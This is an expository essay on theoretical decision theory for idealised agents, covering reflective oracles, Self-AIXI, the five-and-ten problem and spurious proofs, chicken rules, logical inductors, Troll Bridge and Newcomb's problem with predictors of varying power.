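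Some games have several equilibria. Two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Both keep left with one reflective oracle and right with another. With a third, each chooses a side at random, so they crash half the time. The drivers need to consult the same oracle, because with different oracles one might keep left and the other right.

### A grain of truth

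In these games the agents already knew the rules and one another's programs. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has to learn how its world works, but it never considers a world that contains an agent like itself. If it is in such a world, its beliefs lack what game theorists call a grain of truth, a positive probability for the way things are.

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem and always choose the best reply to those beliefs. They showed that if each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are really using, the players learn to predict one another and end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The difficulty is finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which member of the class they face.

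It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best replies to their own members. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects such an opponent should cooperate until a defection seems likely enough and then defect forever, and this strategy is also in the class. But if we add "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

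Their solution is the class of all programs that can consult a particular reflective oracle. An agent in this class can weight every program in it by a Solomonoff prior and combine their predictions, using the oracle to fill in the probabilities of programs that never stop. The combined predictor is also a program with access to the oracle. The agent that chooses the best action according to that predictor is one too, because it can compare actions by the method above. The agent therefore belongs to the class it has beliefs about, and can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

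Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that, in a wide range of games, no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once. One condition is, roughly, that for every random strategy the class contains a deterministic one that uses only moves the random one makes fairly often. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that the oracle's class does not meet this condition, because it contains a strategy that numbers all the programs and, in round t, asks the oracle about program t and does the opposite. This strategy differs from every deterministic program in at least one round. In Lloyd's proof, such a strategy led to a contradiction when it reached its own number. With the reflective oracle, it acts at random in that round, as the contrary program does.

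A grain of truth does not guarantee good choices if the agents must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the time. Either could win every round, the first by always playing heads or the second by learning the first's pattern. But each starts out believing that any departure from its routine would very likely bring a reward of zero forever, so neither ever tests this belief, even though both predict what they see quite accurately.

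More exploration, such as Thompson sampling provides, solves the problem. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that such agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they start without knowing the game.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later judged that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated or fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, in which players know the game and don't use Thompson sampling. Their paper supplies the missing proof.

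### Predicting one's own later actions

When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will go on choosing the best action. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent, Self-AIXI, that instead predicts its later actions from what it has done before. For each action available now, it estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as predicted. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

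Self-AIXI can behave better than it predicts because, unlike Professor Procrastinate, it has no weakness of will. Suppose it were in his position and, like him, thought it unlikely that it would write the review. It would also decline. But if it had somehow accepted, it would write the review, because writing would look better than not writing. Its forecast would then improve, and next time it might accept.

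Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI in this way has gaps. It assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers when it predicts itself, but doesn't give a class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues fill this gap with the class of programs that consult a reflective oracle. They keep another assumption, a technical condition about situations that the agent's own policy would not lead to. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for any such class.

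*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a different repair, in which Self-AIXI occasionally takes a random action, and claims that this makes the agent nearly optimal in the long run without the extra assumptions. In the review example, random actions can help because an agent that always declines gets no evidence about what it would do after accepting, so its low forecast may never change. If it sometimes accepts by chance, it finds out that it writes the review.

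### One model of the agent and its world

Self-AIXI still models itself and its environment separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines the two models. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent, and predicts both its actions and its observations. Such an agent can learn about others from its own behaviour. If it has evidence that another agent runs a similar program, its own choice to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

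Meulemans and colleagues argue that a Solomonoff prior already favours universes with similar agents, because such universes have shorter descriptions. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. A description of a universe with two copies can state the program once and add a short instruction to use it twice, whereas two unrelated programs of that length need about 2,000 bits. The prior therefore gives far more weight to a copy than to any particular unrelated program, but not necessarily more than to all unrelated programs together, since there are about 2^1000 possible programs of that length.

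In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability r, its expected utilities are

cooperate: 2r
defect: r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r.

Cooperation is better if r is above 0.75. With an exact copy r is 1, so cooperation is worth 2 and defection 1.

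This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world and recommends the one with the best expected outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. The agent's choice does not cause its twin's, so a causal agent holds the twin's choice fixed. Defecting then gains 1 whatever the twin does, so the causal agent defects. Which theory is right remains disputed. Fallenstein and colleagues built their agents on the causal theory, so two of those agents would both defect even with a perfect oracle. The agents in Meulemans and colleagues' version cooperate because of how they use their predictions.

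Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the true similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy is best according to the agent's own beliefs, including those about itself and about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. They prove that their agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, to within any margin, if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. They use a reflective oracle to meet this condition for a Solomonoff prior over universes.

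The result does not guarantee that twins will cooperate. Experience corrects an agent's beliefs about what happens, but not necessarily its beliefs about what would happen if it took actions it never takes. Twins might both defect forever, each believing that if it cooperated, the other would still defect. Each would predict every round correctly and choose the best action given its beliefs. This would count as a subjective embedded equilibrium, although both would do better by cooperating.

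### No hypothesis has time to run the agent

The oracle answers in one step, even about a program that would run for a thousand years. A program a few lines long could use it to find out which move a much stronger chess program will make. A participant in *World-models containing self-models*, an online discussion about agents that learn to model themselves, objects that the oracle doesn't explain how a weak agent can reason about a stronger one, and so has no obvious counterpart for reasoners with limited computation.

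The same participant uses a count to show how hard this is. Suppose an agent considers every hypothesis of up to l bits and runs each one for t steps. There are about 2^l such hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2^l × t steps. With l = 20 and t = one million, it runs about a million hypotheses for a million steps each, which takes about 10^12 steps. A hypothesis that describes a world containing this agent has to predict the agent's actions, but it has only a million steps, about a millionth of what a full simulation needs.

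Allowing each hypothesis more time does not help, because the agent's running time grows in proportion. Allowing longer hypotheses widens the gap, and at l = 30 the agent runs about a billion times as long as any hypothesis it considers.

The count rules out full simulation but not shortcuts, such as a brief argument about the agent's code or a simple rule that fits its past behaviour. Finding such shortcuts is a problem of logical uncertainty, and the participants agree that this problem is the underlying cause of the difficulty.

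*World-models containing self-models* starts with a problem that a simple rule can solve. A learning system plans by predicting the result of each action, and assumes it will always be free to choose the next one. One action, the trap, gives a fairly large reward but then forces the system to do nothing until the episode ends. Suppose the trap is worth 5 immediately, each ordinary action is worth 1, and the episode lasts ten steps. The system expects 5 + 9 = 14 from the trap and 10 from ordinary actions, so it chooses the trap and gets 5. The paper proposes adding a second model that predicts each state from the previous one without being told the action. This model implicitly learns how the system behaves, including that it does nothing after the trap. The system then expects only 5 from the trap and avoids it.

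The remedy needs no oracle and very little computation, but it can learn only from behaviour. If the agent's code contains a rule for a situation the agent has never met, its past actions may not reveal that rule. An agent that could reason about its own code might discover the rule in advance, but this again requires predicting a large computation with a small one.

### How far the oracle can be approximated

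Fallenstein and colleagues show how to construct the oracle's answers for a finite set of questions, provided that the programs consult the oracle only about questions in the set and that there is a limit on how often each does so. They turn the questions into a game in which any Nash equilibrium supplies consistent answers. With n questions and at most B consultations per program, the game needs n × (2B + 1) players, or 70 players for ten questions and a limit of three consultations. An existing algorithm for finding equilibria can then solve the game. But setting up the payoffs requires working out what each program does after every possible series of answers, so the method does not avoid the work of running a long program.

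Leike and colleagues prove that a computer can also approximate a complete reflective oracle by searching through partial ones. At stage k, a partial oracle covers only the first k questions, rounds its probabilities to multiples of 2^−k and runs each program for at most k steps. The search keeps a candidate that breaks none of the rules so far, tries to extend it to the next stage, and goes back to try another if no extension works. Stage 10 already has about 10^30 possible candidates, though the search need not examine them all. The answers to any given question eventually approach those of a true reflective oracle, but nobody can tell from the search how close they are at any point. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical" but suggest that it could lead to practical methods.

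*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) regards this approximation as an advantage. The best known result for ordinary AIXI is weaker, so the oracle makes the agent easier to approximate and also lets it consider worlds that contain the agent itself. The paper describes the reliance on unlimited computation as the approach's main weakness, and a serious one. The later work on Self-AIXI repairs proofs but does not remove this weakness, and the universal agents of Meulemans and colleagues depend on the same kind of oracle.

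Wyeth and colleagues add that even if people's reasoning about one another resembled a reflective oracle, it would be hard to justify assuming that they all use the same one. They find the assumption more reasonable for a single agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. For agents with limited computation, a participant in *World-models containing self-models* suggests replacing the oracle with Kosoy's optimal predictors, a theory of the best estimates a program can make in limited time. The participant describes both as tools for analysing agents and expects a working algorithm to look more like the system that learned to avoid the trap.

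## An agent that predicts it will take five dollars instead of ten

Someone who can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and who cares only about money, should take the ten. But it is hard to write a program that does so reliably if the program can reason about its own code. The wiki page *5-and-10* gives an informal version of the faulty reasoning. A person supposes that she takes the five. She knows that she always takes the larger sum, so on this supposition five dollars must be more than ten, and she concludes that she should take the five.

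No person would make this mistake, but a program that relies on formal proofs can make a similar one without breaking any rule of logic. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing this first.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple case with two programs. One is the world, which pays out the value of whichever bill the agent takes. The other is the agent, which knows the code of both. For a fixed time, it looks for a proof of any sentence of the form

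if I take the five, I get x dollars, and if I take the ten, I get y dollars,

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

The agent might find such a proof even though the ten really does pay more, because in formal logic an if-then sentence is true whenever its condition is false. So if the agent doesn't take the ten, "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Slepnev (2011) remarks in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* that, by this standard, it is also true that a different choice would have made Santa appear.

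### How a true sentence leads to the five

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about what systems such as Peano arithmetic can prove about their own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P itself. The system can therefore prove statements of this form only for sentences that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof of L, and from these two results it can prove P. So P is provable, and by the theorem's assumption P is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then P, which is what L states. The system can carry out this argument too, so it proves L, and therefore P.

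In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing". An eight-line proof then shows that the agent fails.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P.
3. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
4. The world pays 5 dollars, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent doesn't take the ten, so the second half of P has a false condition and is true as well.
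6. So if P is provable, P is true. Lines 2 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove this too.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. P is true, so the agent can't discover the problem by checking the proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that accepts a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier exploits this by giving the agent a proof that is both valid and spurious.

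More thinking doesn't help either. An agent that runs out of time before it reaches the proof takes the ten by default, so the agent with less computing power does better. Slepnev is unhappy with such a limit because it is a "magic constant" that nobody can derive from the world's code. (Kosoy's measure makes a principle of it, by reasoning as far as it can without ruling out the agent's choice.)

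The example is slightly contrived, because the agent takes the ten unless it finds a proof that favours the five. A less contrived agent would act on the first proof it found about what the two bills pay. If it searched shorter proofs first, it would take the ten, because it is very easy to prove that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short too, and that they hardly get longer when the world becomes harder to predict. If we rewrite the world's code so that it behaves the same way but is much harder to analyse, the proof of the actual payoffs becomes long and the agent finds the spurious proof first.

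### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev's paper contains a repair, called the chicken rule, that he credits to Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks, for each action, whether its formal system proves that it won't take that action. If so, it takes the action immediately. Slepnev's agent can consult an oracle that reports whether a sentence is provable, so it never runs out of time.

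If the system proved "the agent doesn't take the ten", the agent would take the ten, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system proves only true sentences, so it never proves this one. For the same reason, it never proves "the agent doesn't take the five". It can't prove "the agent takes the ten" either, because that implies the agent doesn't take the five.

This also removes the spurious proof. From the world's code, the system proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10 dollars. If the system also proved that the agent gets nothing by taking the ten, it could prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which a sound system can't do. So the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the ten.

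Anyone who trusts the formal system can use this argument to predict the agent's choice. The agent can't if it believes only what the system proves, because the argument depends on the system being sound.

An agent can get the same protection without an explicit rule. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that tries possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. If it starts with 5 dollars for the five and 0 for the ten, it takes the five. If it starts with an impossibly high payoff for both, such as 1,000 dollars, it takes the ten. If this second agent could prove that it wouldn't take one of the bills, it could also prove "if I take this bill, I get 1,000 dollars", because the "if" part would be false. It would then take a bill for which it had proved this and get at most 10 dollars, which can't happen if its proof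 system is sound.

Benson-Tilsen proves that if we must fix the order without knowing the true payoffs, we can guarantee the best choice only by starting every action at or above the highest possible payoff. Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way for this class of agents to guarantee the best choice. The solution is still not very satisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. Benson-Tilsen adds that an agent able to rewrite its own code might well delete the rule.

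### No evidence about the ten

An agent that works with probabilities can wrongly take the five dollars even without a spurious proof. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff from taking each bill. The agent takes the five if its estimate for the five is higher, and the ten otherwise. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, this agent ends up taking the five every time.

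In his construction, one of the traders whose bets set the inductor's prices starts with most of the money. Its bets are conditional and lapse if their condition turns out false. It bets that the ten will pay nothing if the agent takes it, and it bets enough to push the estimate for the ten close to zero. It also keeps the estimate for the five at 5 dollars, which is correct, so the agent takes the five. The bets about the five were accurate and the bets about the ten lapse, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

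Other traders may bet that the ten pays 10 dollars, but they don't have enough money to move the estimate. Their bets lapse too, so they can't earn more by being right. No trader exploits the market, so the inductor meets the logical induction criterion even though its estimate for the ten is wrong every day.

This happens with only some logical inductors. If the money were distributed differently at the start, the same agent could take the ten. In the discussion under Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat explains that logical inductors are too complicated to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case. He expects the problems they find this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, though he calls this a difficult question.

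A participant in the same discussion suggests keeping the agent slightly unsure what it will do, by giving money to traders who would keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat replies that this wouldn't be enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten now and then, even if the market always assigns that action some probability.

An agent can be uncertain about what it will do and still have unreasonable expectations about its options. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It can give the right path a small positive probability, which lets it calculate what to expect from going right without dividing by zero. But it expects the right path to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly.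 If the agent goes left because of this expectation, its reasoning is circular, since going right is a sign of damage only if an undamaged agent would go left.

### Making the agent try both

The agent has to take the ten sometimes to learn what it pays. Forced exploration makes the agent take every action occasionally, whatever it expects to gain. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes an action whenever the inductor's probability for that action falls below a threshold, such as 1 per cent. This extends the chicken rule from proofs to probabilities. Keeping the agent away from the ten now costs the rich trader money, because some of its bets are settled and it loses them.

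The agent learns to take the ten almost always. If it still has a 1 per cent chance of having to take the five, its average payoff is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 dollars.

Losing five cents matters little, but the same rule would also make the agent try actions that could kill it. If it had a 1 per cent chance each day of trying a certainly fatal action, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 days.

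Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. But an unpredictable action can have different consequences from a predictable one. They imagine someone applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who would never steal. An applicant who steals only when a random device tells her to may still get the job, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or may excuse it as a single lapse. She might then learn that stealing pays, even though she would never get the job if her policy were to steal.

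Garrabrant gives a numerical version of this difficulty. Suppose that, besides the bill, the agent receives 100 dollars multiplied by the inductor's probability that it will take the five. If the agent always takes the five and the inductor predicts this, it gets 5 + 100 = 105 dollars. If it always takes the ten and the inductor predicts that, it gets only 10. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so on any given day the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes. Taking the ten therefore always seems 5 dollars better, so the agent learns to take it and loses nearly all of the bonus.

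### The troll at the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a test, based on results by Eisenstat, that causes trouble for all of these repairs. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and taking a worse route through the stream is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it, but only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Being blown up is worth −10.

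In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and its formal system is inconsistent. The agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. Suppose the system proves that crossing pays −10, but the agent crosses anyway. It would cross only if it had also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10. Since the agent crosses, the system can also prove that it crosses, from the record of the agent's run. The system has proved two different payoffs for an action it can prove the agent takes, so it is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the system proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent goes through the stream instead.

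Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by walking across a bridge. He doesn't object to its decision not to cross. A consistent system can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that requires proof can't establish that the bridge is safe.

An agent that weighs probabilities does no better. Suppose it gives every theorem probability 1 and follows a chicken rule: it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If it is provable that crossing has utility −10, the agent prefers the stream, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the bridge would then explode. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing has utility −10, and the agent is again certain of it.

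The size of the loss doesn't matter. Suppose an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. Crossing would be worth it unless the chance of an explosion was above about 99.99999 per cent, so an agent with any reasonable doubt about its own logic should cross. The agent still takes the stream, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion.

Forced exploration doesn't solve the problem if the troll counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. Demski claims that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop crossing. He doesn't give the argument for this case.

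That omission matters because the versions he does prove assume an agent that believes everything provable. For an agent with limited computation, "provable" is ambiguous. If it means provable in principle, the agent may not have found the proof yet, and may cross because it still expects to gain. If it means provable within the agent's own limits, the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The version for proofs of limited length has extra conditions that a particular agent may not meet. Demski thinks it is enough for the agent to accept the proofs it sees and eventually see this one.

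An agent that learns only by trial and error avoids this problem if it starts out optimistic. It crosses because it expects to gain, the troll leaves it alone, and it keeps crossing. The test is hard only for agents that reason about their own logic. Demski calls their situation a catch-22. The chicken rule leads to the bad proof at the bridge, but dropping the rule allows the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent, which are much more common than the bad proof.

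Some have tried to recognise spurious proofs by their length. In the discussion of Slepnev's paper, one reader suggests ignoring any if-then sentence whose shortest proof shows that its condition is false. Slepnev answers that he could defeat this test by changing the formal system so that some proofs become longer. Eisenstat's bridge problem was originally a counterexample to a proposal of this kind.

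### Whether an agent should know its choice

The chicken rule and forced exploration both keep the agent from being sure what it will do. One view is that an agent needs this uncertainty to choose well. If it is certain that its program outputs "ten", then supposing that it outputs "five" contradicts something it knows, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. To reason sensibly about taking the five, the agent must either be less than certain or stop drawing conclusions at some point. Benson-Tilsen sees the result about search orders as small evidence that logically omniscient agents can't avoid crippling their self-knowledge, and as a reason to develop a theory of logical uncertainty. Levi similarly said that an option isn't open to a person who is certain she won't take it.

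The opposite view is that people often know what they will do and still think sensibly about the alternatives. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a woman knows that she will take the ten. If someone asks what would happen if she took the five, she can say that she would have five dollars. She might add that she would have to be blind to do that, which is an odd prediction but doesn't tempt her to take the five. Likewise, someone who knows which move a simple noughts-and-crosses program will make can still work out what would happen if it made a different one, by applying the rules of the game to that move and ignoring the code that prevents it.

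In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that a chess player considering a strange move should work out where it leads without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move as mad when her rejecting it is the only reason it looks mad. Another participant argues that the agent is right not to cross the bridge, because it would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. It would then also have proved that its own logic was consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do.

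A program could imitate the person who follows the rules of the game. Benson-Tilsen notes that it could work out what any program that took the five would receive, instead of what would follow if this particular program took it. This gives the right answers in the five-and-ten problem, but the method works only if the agent already knows which part of the world is its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whoever writes down a decision problem settles this in advance by marking where the agent's choice goes. A real agent might have copies elsewhere, written in code that it doesn't immediately recognise. If it imagined changing only its own output, it would be wrong about what the copies would do.

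I think the case for self-ignorance is weaker than it first looks.

The agent with the cosmic ray is unsure what it will do, and it still has a bad reason for going left. Benson-Tilsen's model also allows an agent that can prove what it will choose and chooses correctly. Suppose the agent first checks whether each bill would pay 10 dollars, the highest possible payoff, and takes the ten if they tie. It can prove that the ten pays 10 and that nothing pays more, so it can prove that it will take the ten. Because it can then prove that it won't take the five, it can also prove that the five would pay 10. This belief is as empty as the one that misled the original agent, but it does no harm because the agent takes the ten in a tie. An agent that is certain of its choice can therefore hold empty beliefs about the alternatives, and the harm they do depends on which of them it acts on.

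### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) does not use beliefs about untaken actions. Its agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives the actual reward. The theory does not refer to the rewards the other options would have given.

The agent considers hypotheses, which are programs that output a recommended option and a promised reward. It must meet two conditions. First, in the long run, its reward estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. Second, if a hypothesis's promised reward keeps exceeding the agent's own estimate, the agent may reject that hypothesis only if it has repeatedly followed the recommendations and the rewards have fallen short of those promised by a total that grows without limit.

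Consider an agent that always takes the five and estimates that it will get 5 dollars. One hypothesis recommends the ten and promises 10 dollars, which is always more than the agent's estimate. The agent therefore has to test the hypothesis, and each test pays exactly 10 dollars. Because the shortfall between what was promised and what was paid stays at zero, the agent may reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. After that, its estimate must be at least 10 dollars. Since it must not overestimate, it has to earn 10 dollars on average, which it can do only by taking the ten almost every time.

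Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up without limit, so even a hypothesis with little money can eventually afford another test.

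A rich hypothesis can't keep this agent taking the five dollars the way Garrabrant's rich trader did. The trader's bets about the ten always lapsed, but in the auction a hypothesis can make promises only about the option it recommends. To beat a bid of 10 dollars for the ten, a hypothesis that recommends the five has to bid at least 10 dollars. It then receives 5, so it loses at least 5 dollars each time it wins and eventually runs out of money.

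The method also handles a problem where the payoffs depend on the agent's own choice. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always chose the best option would run into a contradiction. If it knew that it would take the certain 0.5, the other option would be worth 1 and it should take that instead, but then that option would be worth 0. The bounded agent only has to notice that it gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, while it always gets the promised payoff when it follows the hypothesis that recommends the certain option.

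Oesterheld and colleagues accept that randomising can help an agent, but they don't think rationality should require it. Their agent must keep testing hypotheses under which it would earn more, but the tests can become so rare that they don't lower its long-run average. In the five-and-ten problem that average is 10 dollars, compared with 9.95 for the agent that explores 1 per cent of the time.

The guarantee covers only the long run, so the agent may take the five for the first million days. It doesn't apply to an agent that faces a choice only once. Like a logical inductor, the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it has to consider. It may still refuse to cross Demski's bridge. If the troll treats a test as a dumb reason to cross, every test ends in an explosion, which gives the agent good evidence for taking the stream.

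### A mistake or a preference

A 2026 suggestion is that Garrabrant's agent doesn't fail. On this view, a preference is just a concept that helps us predict what an agent will do. An agent that takes the five every time strongly prefers the five, so a utility function that ranks the ten higher doesn't describe it. Someone who wanted an agent that takes the ten would change the order in which the inductor lists its traders.

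This description fits the agent's behaviour as long as it takes only fives. But its code compares estimated payoffs, and it takes the five because its estimate for the ten is close to zero. Suppose a malfunction makes it take the ten once. It gets 10 dollars, and the rich trader loses money on its bets that the ten would be worthless. If the trader loses enough, the estimate for the ten rises and the agent takes the ten from then on. An agent that really preferred fives would keep taking them even after learning that the ten pays more.

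## An agent with more computing power than its predictor

In one version of the five-and-ten problem, the agent with less computing power does better because it runs out of time before it finds the spurious proof. More computing power can also hurt an agent that isn't misled by spurious proofs, if someone rewards it based on a prediction of what it will choose.

The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in a 1969 paper. A predictor sets out two closed boxes, one small and one large. The agent can take the large box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted one-boxing, and nothing if he predicted two-boxing. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, adds that the predictor has played the game hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

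| | He predicted one box | He predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Causal decision theory treats the contents as fixed and recommends taking both boxes, because the second row is better by 1,000 dollars in each column. A friend who could see into the large box would always advise taking both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability r, one-boxing has an expected value of 1,000,000r dollars and two-boxing has an expected value of 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − r) dollars. One-boxing has the higher expected value if r is above 0.5005. Lewis (1979) notes that the two theories therefore disagree even when the agent thinks the predictor is quite unreliable.

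UDT also takes one box. It compares whole policies, and this predictor gives a million dollars to agents whose policy is to take one.

### Simulating the predictor

In a variant by Gary Drescher, the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The predictor understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much the agent can compute, but doesn't simulate the agent in detail. The agent uses UDT and can simulate the predictor completely.

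The agent runs this simulation and learns what he predicted. Under UDT, the agent ignores what it has observed but not what it has calculated, so it now treats the prediction as certain. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the large box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty, so the agent takes both whatever the simulation shows.

The predictor can work this out without following the simulation, much as anyone can predict a program whose last line always outputs A. He leaves the large box empty, and the agent gets 1,000 dollars. An agent that couldn't simulate him, and knew only that he was good at understanding programs like itself, would have taken one box and got a million dollars.

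The harm comes from how the agent uses the result. Before the simulation, it could reason that if its program takes one box, the predictor will foresee this and fill the box. Afterwards it gives probability 1 to the box being empty, and conditioning on its own choice can't change that, so one-boxing seems to be worth nothing. A program that ran the same simulation and took one box anyway would have found the box full. But it would have had to turn down 1,000 dollars that it already knew it could take without losing anything.

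A causal decision theorist would say that the simulation did no harm, because the agent should have taken both boxes in any case. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks one-boxing is right when the agent can't calculate the prediction.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a formal version with two proof systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. In both cases the paper considers, the predictor fills the large box only if it proves that the agent will one-box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

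In the first case, the predictor can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent can search only proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. The agent's stronger axioms give it a short proof that the box will be full if and only if it takes one box. It therefore proves that one-boxing pays a million. It can't prove that any action pays more, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

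In the second case the agent and the predictor swap systems, so the agent has time to follow the predictor's entire calculation. If the large box is full, the agent's first search finds that two-boxing pays 1,001,000 dollars. If the large box is empty, the first two searches fail and the third finds that two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars. The predictor can prove in a few lines of ZFC that the agent will take both boxes, so he leaves the large one empty.

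A comment on this result points out that the second agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Since the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, one could argue that it is right to take both boxes. The commenter is troubled that the agent proves one-boxing pays nothing and never proves that it pays a million.

An agent with so much computing power could also try to outwit the predictor by simulating him and doing the opposite of what he predicts, like Lloyd's reverser, but this would be even worse. A predictor whose axioms are sound couldn't prove that the agent would take one box, since his proof would make the agent take both. He would therefore leave the box empty, and the agent, treating this as a prediction of two-boxing, would take only the empty box and get nothing.

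In another variant, the predictor simulates the agent for a fixed number of steps and assumes it will two-box if it hasn't decided by then. Thinking too long costs the agent a million dollars here too, but the agent can avoid this loss by deciding to one-box before the limit.

### A digit of π in place of the coin

Nesov's coin problem causes similar trouble when a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* uses the parity of a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for 100 dollars. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent 10,000 dollars, provided that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd.

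As with the coin, an agent that gives each parity a probability of one half expects to gain 4,950 dollars from a policy of paying and nothing from a policy of refusing. But if the agent calculates the digit before deciding and finds that it is odd, paying would mean a certain loss of 100 dollars, so it refuses. The predictor knows that the agent reasons this way, so such agents also get nothing when the digit is even.

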